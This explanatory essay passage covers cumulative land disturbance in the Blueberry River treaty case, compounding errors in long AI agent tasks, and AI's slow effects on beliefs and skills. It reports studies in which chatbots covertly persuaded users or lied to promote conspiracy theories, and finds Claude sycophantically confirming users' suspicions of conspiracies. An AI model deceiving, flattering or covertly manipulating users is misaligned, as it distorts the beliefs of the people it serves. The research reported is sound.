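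In reply, the province listed hunting, fishing and berry-picking trips that members had made in every year since 2008, and argued that moose hunters were about as successful as in the 1960s. Burke answered that members did much of this hunting outside the heart of the territory because they could no longer hunt closer to home. A list of successful trips is weak evidence that a way of life is secure, because people can keep making trips while the places to make them disappear.

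### A test that applies before everything is lost

The court could have set the bar for a breach very low or very high. If any interference with hunting broke the treaty, even the first sawmill would have been a breach, although the treaty expressly allowed lumbering. The province relied on a 2005 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada said that a First Nation could sue if "no meaningful right to hunt" remained. The province denied that it wanted to wait until the right was totally lost, but Burke thought its argument led to that result.

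Burke rejected that standard because it would put the government's power to take land above the promise that hunting would continue. It would also make courts wait until a First Nation had lost its way of life, when they could do little to restore it. Burke instead asked whether Blueberry's rights, judged as part of its way of life, had been "significantly or meaningfully diminished", and found that they had.

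This is close to a survivability criterion, because it allows a court to step in while people can still recover. Even so, the ruling came too late for caribou hunting, which the treaty protected but Blueberry's members had already stopped. The test is also hard to apply in advance. Burke found that the territory had passed a "tipping point" but gave no date or percentage for it, and an official considering one more application cannot easily tell whether that project would diminish a way of life. The 35% limit for caribou is much easier to apply, although a herd at the limit still has about a 40% chance of failing to sustain itself.

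### Why the permits did not add up to protection

An oil or gas company needed approval from two bodies. The Ministry of Energy and Mines sold rights to underground gas, and the Oil and Gas Commission issued permits for work on the surface. The Ministry largely left the Commission to consider treaty rights. When lawyers asked one of the Commission's witnesses about those rights or about cumulative effects, he often answered that they were a matter for "government". Each body believed the other was doing more about these issues than it actually was.

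Companies also applied for parts of a project separately. A company might consult Blueberry about clearing land for a well, then add a processing plant with less consultation. Blueberry received hundreds of applications a year, and when it objected, it often got the same form letter back.

The Commission had a tool for tracking total disturbance, but it covered only four of the nine things it was meant to measure, over areas too large to show damage in the centre of the territory. When disturbance passed a set level, companies had to report more but did not have to stop. Similarly, the yearly incident totals under California's AI law trigger no further duty.

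Forestry had a cumulative limit, but it applied to timber. The province's Chief Forester sets the volume that companies may cut each year, starting from how much wood the land can keep producing. A plantation can keep producing wood and still be useless to caribou. The limit is supposed to be reviewed at least every ten years, but the Chief Forester left it unchanged from 2003 to 2018.

In 2015 the province's Auditor General warned that the forests ministry lacked clear direction and the powers it needed to manage cumulative effects. The province adopted a new framework for managing these effects in 2016, but it set no limits. By the summer of 2020 officials had finished only one of the first four assessments, the one on grizzly bears. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), an advocacy group, described the province's approach as one of "fragmentation, lack of accountability, unenforceability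 and delay".

Giltrow (2022), Blueberry's lawyer, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that Blueberry members had been warning the government about the harm for more than 20 years. Burke found that the province had known of their concerns for at least a decade. Better monitoring would have helped the province measure the damage, but Blueberry mainly lacked a way to stop it.

### A limit on new disturbance

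Burke ruled that the province had broken the treaty and could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed Blueberry's rights. The court suspended that ban for six months and ordered both sides to negotiate enforceable ways of managing the cumulative harm. The province chose not to appeal, according to the news report *B.C. government, Blueberry River First Nations reach land management agreement*. Slides from the B.C. government's *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop* show that the ruling affected about 4% of British Columbia's land.

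An early deal created a $35 million fund for restoring land and dealt with projects that had permits but had not started, according to the B.C. government's *Initial agreement between Blueberry River First Nations and the Province of BC*. The full agreement followed in January 2023. Fasken's *BC Agreement with Blueberry River and Other Nations Reopen Land to Development* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists protection for high-value areas, a cap on "new disturbance" and royalty deductions for companies that restore land. Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* says a $200 million restoration fund was to run until June 2025 and Blueberry River would receive $87.5 million.

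The old system had no cap on clearing. The new cap's effect depends on how companies lay out the land they clear. For oil and gas, the cap began at 750 hectares a year, or 0.02% of the territory. If companies used all of that for roads 10 metres wide through untouched land, they would bring about 380 square kilometres, or 1% of the territory, within 250 metres of a disturbance every year. If they cleared the same area as a single square block, they would bring only about 10 square kilometres within that distance. A cap on hectares therefore needs a plan for where companies clear.

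Nobody can yet tell from the land whether restoration has worked. The province does not count a road or seismic line as restored until 35 years after the disturbance on upland, or at least 100 years on lowland. The Oil and Gas Commission estimated that restoring the seismic lines in northeastern British Columbia would cost about $500 million, though that region extends well beyond Blueberry's territory.

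### The American rule that agencies must look

American federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told them to include cumulative impacts, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. The first Trump administration removed this definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the second Trump administration rescinded the Council's regulations altogether, leaving each agency to rely on its own procedures.

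In May 2025 the US Supreme Court also narrowed what judges can demand of agencies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should give agencies wide latitude in setting the scope of their reviews.

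These changes make it easier to approve projects without assessing cumulative damage, but the 1978 definition never set a limit on it either. An agency could report severe cumulative damage and approve the project anyway. Blueberry's treaty gave it a right that the province had to respect, but most places harmed by many small decisions have no such protection.

### Delay, baselines and the last applicant

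Critics say cumulative review is slow because each applicant or official has to gather data on everyone else's projects. *Yahey* partly supports them, because the case took six years and the agreement almost another 19 months. But much of that time was spent working out the total damage after it had been done. Where a regional limit already exists, an official only has to check how much of it is left.

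Choosing a baseline is harder. Suppose each project disturbs 1% of the remaining undisturbed land. Assessors could accurately report a small effect every time, yet after 100 projects only 37% of the land would still be undisturbed. Measuring from a fixed date avoids this problem, but using 1899 would have counted every farm and town built since then as damage. The Supreme Court of Canada had already held that Treaty 8 did not freeze nineteenth-century land use, and Burke used the way of life promised in the treaty as the baseline rather than the landscape of 1899.

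The choice of area matters as much as the choice of date. Industry and farming had directly altered 13% of Blueberry's territory, or about 4,900 square kilometres. That is 2.5% of the 194,000 square kilometres that the province said Blueberry's ancestors and related groups had used in 1899, and 0.6% of the whole treaty area. Burke used the smaller territory because the treaty right depends on where a community hunts, and few people can feed a family from a forest several hundred kilometres away.

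A cumulative limit can also seem unfair to whoever applies last. If earlier companies have disturbed 34.9% of a caribou range and the limit is 35%, a company that wants another 0.2% will be refused, even if every earlier project was larger. Regulators can reduce the unfairness by dividing up the allowed disturbance in advance, as British Columbia now does with its cap. They could also let the last applicant restore an equal area, but a promise of restoration is worth much less than intact forest if recovery takes 35 years or more.

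A company can also be refused a permit without being blamed for the damage other companies did. Blueberry sued the province, which had approved the earlier projects and collected royalties from them, and did not ask the most recent company to pay for the damage from those projects.

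## Small errors that build up in long AI tasks

The clearings in British Columbia were visible from the air, but the mistakes an AI agent makes during a long task can be both small and hidden. An agent that updates a company's records may get nearly every entry right, but later work will rely on the wrong entries as much as on the right ones.

By the formula for repeated small chances, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 99.99% per step, or a tenth as many errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a success rate of $s$ if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

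$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% reliability, an agent has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931 steps. A short test would hardly distinguish the last two agents, although one can handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Long tasks are harder than it predicts if one mistake leads to others, and easier if the agent notices and fixes its mistakes.

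### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a simple plan for a long time. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

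The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a made-up history with a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect after a correct history but not after a faulty one, so task length could not explain the decline. One likely reason is that models learn to continue text in the most probable way, and after many mistakes another mistake is a probable continuation.

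Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, though newer models have since replaced both.

Reasoning does not remove every source of error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that extra blocks of text disrupted the work within each step far less than they disrupted a counter that the model updated at every step. An agent working through a list can therefore process every item correctly and still lose its place.

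### Whether the risk changes during a task

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

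In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's data. An agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. A constant failure rate would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

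Ord withdrew the idea of a constant risk in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used the formula

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^{k}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $c$ sets the time scale. The risk per minute is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions give very different predictions:

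| | Constant risk ($k = 1$) | Falling risk ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Longest task with 90% success | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-risk version, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Nobody can yet say which curve is right, so a company that needs 99% reliability cannot work out a safe task length from the 50% horizon.

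The risk may also only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates across different tasks cannot separate a change in risk during a task from differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The average risk is 5.5% in the first minute. After half an hour, it has fallen to about 1.5% because nearly all the attempts still going are on the easier tasks. The risk within each task has not changed. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the same tasks repeatedly.

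Other studies have found rising risks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a risk that accelerates as the task gets longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 attempts. If errors were independent, one of the models, Qwen3 30B, would have succeeded on 33% of long tasks, but it managed only 22%. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones, while the same assumption gives 34%, so some models must have declined more slowly than it implies. No single curve describes every agent, so anyone who relies on an agent should measure its decline on their own tasks.

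### Documents that deteriorate with each edit

A wrong running total is easy to spot because there is only one right answer. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a way to measure damage to more ordinary work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, computer code and sheet music, and wrote pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. They gave each model ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the original content survived:

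| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 looked equally good after two edits, but after 20 they were 16 points apart. Over 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 and was still falling, though more slowly than at first. Each edit took place in a new session with no history of the model's earlier mistakes, so the damage carried over through the document itself.

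At least 80% of the damage came from large losses rather than many tiny errors. The models often got through a pair of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. A rule that rejected any edit with a large loss would therefore have prevented most of the damage. But Laban and colleagues could measure each loss only because every pair of edits was supposed to restore the original document. In ordinary work the document is supposed to change, and nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

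Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting material, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a complete table, so better models may do less damage overall, but a larger share of it may go unnoticed.

These results come from a deliberately hard test. Python code was an exception, with an average loss of less than 1%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the paper attracted attention, says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking work as they go. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help, but more specialised software might.

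*ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) used newer models than that test did, and had them write code for working three-dimensional scenes. Scores still fell as the number of stages grew. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it had scored on short sequences, as did Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Scenes with more stages may also be harder in other ways, so the decline can't be attributed to accumulated errors alone.

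### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that errors need not accumulate comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even then, to complete all of them without a mistake.

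The system gave each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to produce the next move and the new position. The system requested the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed only that answer to the next step. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning.

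Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

Without voting, a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 99.9%. A lead of four would give the same chance over a billion moves. The total number of votes therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

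Voting has to happen at every small step because two long answers rarely match exactly, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes. Sinha and colleagues tried voting on much longer stretches of work and found only marginal gains.

For voting to work, the right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time on one move and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of getting that move right to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead cuts it to 2%. One such move in a million would probably ruin the game. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to far more moves on which the first two votes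 were both wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the plan is known in advance, each move has one right answer, and the position can be described in full in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could solve it instantly, but they wanted to test whether models could follow a long procedure. Voting would not have revealed a wrong strategy, because every copy would have followed it. An agent that writes a market report or designs an experiment has to choose its own plan, and two good answers may look quite different.

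### Avoiding, detecting and undoing errors

An agent that fails more often can be safer if it flags its failures. Suppose one agent fails 100 out of 1,000 tasks but flags 95 of those failures, while another fails only 50 and flags none. The first leaves five hidden failures and the second 50. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure separately whether agents behave consistently, cope with disruption, recognise when they are likely to fail and limit the harm when they do. They tested 15 models and found that large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. They left the severity of harm out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

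Agents are often poor judges of their own work. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction without feedback is especially unlikely to fix. If that is right, hidden errors will remain a problem even as models improve.

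Research on recovery often starts after someone has found the error. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, measured how well small and medium-sized models recover when a tool fails or returns a bad result. Their recovery process starts when the system detects a failure. Their benchmarks also include a checker that has the right answer, but someone who relies on an agent to summarise 500 contracts has no such checker.

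A system can detect an error and still fail to undo it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a check. If another tool then breaks, a system that restores the latest copy will bring back the faulty edit. The agent may repair the edit and finish with a good document, so a test of the final result would miss the decision to restore the wrong copy. Sometimes the system should not continue at all. For example, if an agent loses its connection while making a payment, trying again could pay the bill twice.

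*PatchWrite* (2026) describes software that manages edits to papers drafted by AI systems. It limits each edit to a small part of the text and keeps the edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check against the evidence. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. In tests with planted faults, it protected the rest of the paper every time. The tests used short articles and one model, and the method may work less well where checks are harder to automate.

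### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose an agent cleaning research data labels some weights in pounds as kilograms. Every later calculation may be correct and pass its own check, but the results will still be wrong. Other researchers may cite those results, and another agent may use the data to choose the next experiment, making more and more work depend on the original error. Correcting the table would take minutes, but finding and redoing everything based on it could take months.

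Checks on single steps can also miss damage to the whole. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often made plausible edits to one part of a document but lost track of the rest. For instance, they edited individual pages of a PDF but left outdated or misplaced pages in the finished file. Reading the output back did not replace precise checks for each type of document.

Periodic checks of the whole work can help a great deal, even if they are imperfect. Suppose the agent that is 99.9% reliable per step over 1,000 steps has a reviewer who checks everything after each 100 steps. The reviewer catches nine out of ten faulty stretches and, after each catch, sends the agent back to the last version that passed. The chance of a clean final result rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as making every step ten times as reliable. The agent repeats only about 90 steps on average.

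More frequent checks work only if the reviewer misses errors at random. If a tenth of the errors are a kind the reviewer cannot see, checking more often with the same method will never find them. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of a clean result drops back to about 37%. These errors build up like a pollutant that never breaks down. To find them, the reviewer needs a different method, such as comparing the agent's records with bank statements or repeating a few measurements from scratch.

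A limit on the error rate per step is enough when people know roughly how many steps the task will take, can check each step against a definite answer before the next begins, and have reason to think errors are independent. The puzzle meets these conditions, and code with thorough tests may come close. Keeping company records and doing research usually don't, so people who delegate such work to agents also need to check the work as a whole at regular intervals.

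The time between audits has to be shorter than the time clean copies are kept. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but audits its records every 90, about two-thirds of the errors it finds will be older than its oldest backup. It will have to correct those errors from other sources, if any exist. Keeping one copy from each audit would be a cheap improvement, though restoring that copy could still lose the company up to 90 days of good work.

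## Slow effects of AI use on beliefs and skills

Auditing an AI agent's work helps only if the auditor can still recognise a mistake. If people who rely on AI slowly lost that ability, errors would build up in their beliefs as well as their records. Epistemic degradation, a decline in people's ability to form accurate beliefs, is similar to the "epistemic erosion" that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among the risks that accumulate. The paper also lists "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

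AI could cause such a decline by shifting what people believe, by letting their skills lapse, or by filling shared sources with errors. Researchers have studied beliefs and skills directly, though mostly over weeks or months. There is much less evidence on shared sources.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

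Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

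This is good evidence against the fear that a developer could covertly swing an electorate within two months, but weaker evidence about small effects. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically make two group averages differ by about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that chance difference, but the true covert effect could still be zero or several times the estimate.

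Whether such an effect would add up over years depends on how quickly it fades. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and people tried to change the views of British participants in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

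If AI's effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. If a covert chatbot added 1 point every eight weeks, the shift without fading would reach 6.5 points after a year and 32 after five. With fading at that rate, it would reach about 3 points after a year and level off below 3.5. An eight-week experiment cannot distinguish these cases, just as three years of measurements could hardly distinguish the two polluted lakes.

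The lower figure is a rough guide, because it assumes that the effect of occasional remarks over months fades as the effect of one intense conversation did. The 1.9 points that remained might also be permanent, and repeated conversations could then add to them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, which they name as a question for future research.

The covert experiment also concerned a single policy, whereas people consult the same chatbot about their health, their money and their neighbours. It argued against each person's existing view, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out across a population, but a developer could push everyone in the same direction. Shifting the votes of 1% of 100 million voters would change a million votes, enough to reverse a close election, though hardly any individual would notice a change. Rose's argument about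 small risks to large populations applies here too.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong persuasion seen in experiments has not appeared in the real world. That counts against large effects, because campaigns and intelligence agencies would have good reason to exploit them. But a drift of a point or two over several years would be much harder to separate from ordinary changes in opinion. OpenAI's framework does not track this kind of harm because the company removed persuasion from its list.

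### When persuasion makes beliefs more accurate

A change of mind is not a harm in itself, and AI can leave people better informed. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. AI can also talk people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that this effect weakened sharply when the AI was told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, nor did warning participants that it would try to persuade them.

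In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

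Several of the study's other results are encouraging. Later corrections reversed the damage, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Participants who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what people wrote. False beliefs may therefore spread less readily from these conversations than true ones.

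Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against false claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that the AI had lied when a larger share of its claims was false (correlation 0.05).

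People may also challenge an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

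Some of the change is in confidence rather than opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI about issues such as housing and immigration made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI could not make people more confident, even when that was its task. A survey of confidence cannot show whether people's judgement is getting better or worse, because becoming less confident is good for someone who was too sure of a mistaken view but bad for someone who had good reasons for their view.

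### Twenty-eight million conversations a year

Persuasion experiments assign people to conversations, but much of the risk may come from conversations people seek out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It used AI models to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions they might regret.

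The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. Claude usually agreed too eagerly with what users said, and rarely made things up outright. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

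Sharma and colleagues work out what such a low rate could mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000\ \text{a day}.$$

That comes to about 28 million conversations a year. This number is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not measure the damage to society.

The count covers conversations that could distort beliefs, whether or not they did. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which would be about 17.5 million a year. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably too low, since people can act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot again. The 28 million conversations might involve 28 million people once each, or 280,000 people a hundred times each. These would be very different problems, but the researchers could not tell which was happening because they looked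 at each conversation in isolation.

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. In tests, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error can still label a moderate case severe. If the AI wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of all the conversations it labelled severe.

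The most important missing figures are how many of these people would have believed the same things without AI, and how long the beliefs last. Someone who suspects a conspiracy can also find agreement in an online forum, for example. If most people drop a false belief within a week, the number who hold one at any time stays fairly small, but beliefs that last for years would accumulate. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations shaped by those beliefs. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people over time.

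They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, particularly from about June. The rise might reflect changes in the models, in how much users trusted them, or in which users left ratings. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regretting it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about regretted messages to former partners much sooner than about false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to train chatbots. Selecting the answers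 it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so training with it would not have corrected the problem.

### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

Skills are easier to measure than beliefs, especially where experts agree on what counts as success. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced such a system, doctors became worse at finding adenomas without it, detecting them in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%.

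Such a large fall across 1,443 procedures is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared periods before and after the change, without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that studies of this kind cannot establish how large or lasting such effects are.

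A newer trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using it. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
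|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about the same after they stopped using AI as they had before they started. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly either.

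Both studies' findings may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so they may have fallen out of the habit of searching as hard. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect could disappear after doctors stop using AI, but their trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, and the low end would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Their group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

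Losing some unaided skill can be worthwhile if doctors do better with AI than they did without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so any loss of skill would have brought them no benefit in return.

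Unaided skill matters most when the AI is wrong. Sánchez reports that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer, and that even doctors trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. A flaw in a widely used system can lead to the same mistake in hundreds of clinics at once, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes are limited to one clinic.

Recovery also depends on having learned the skill in the first place. All the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Polish study involved only experienced doctors, so neither study can show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from their first day. Hospitals could cheaply guard against losing the unaided skill by having every doctor perform some procedures without AI each year and recording the detection rate. They would need to start while they still employed people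 who could teach it.

### More papers and fewer independent sources

Even people with good judgement reach false conclusions if their sources are wrong. Research papers are an important shared source, and AI has made them much easier to produce. Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, have grown strongly in recent years.

Moderators and reviewers may not be able to keep up with submissions, and errors in a paper that nobody has time to check can spread to the work of everyone who cites it. Limiting how many papers each person may submit would stop a few people from flooding a server, but the total could still grow as more people submitted.

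A larger number of papers does not prove that knowledge is getting worse, since some of the extra papers report real discoveries and AI can also help find mistakes. There is some evidence that research is becoming less varied. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI tools published more and received more citations, but as a group covered a narrower range of topics. Many of those tools predate chatbots, so the result does not show how chatbots affect research.

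Sources that share an origin are also less useful for checking one another. Suppose three articles each have a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong, and wrong articles all give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 1 in 1,000 cases. If the fact in all three came from the same AI system, they will all be wrong in 10% of cases, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

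AI use can also lead many people to get the same advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of the roughly 4,000 American participants had a short conversation with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and this advice changed both their planned and actual spending, though their understanding of economics hardly changed. Spending less may be sensible for one household, but if millions cut back in the same month, businesses lose sales and some of those households lose income. Testing the advice on one household at a time would not detect this effect.

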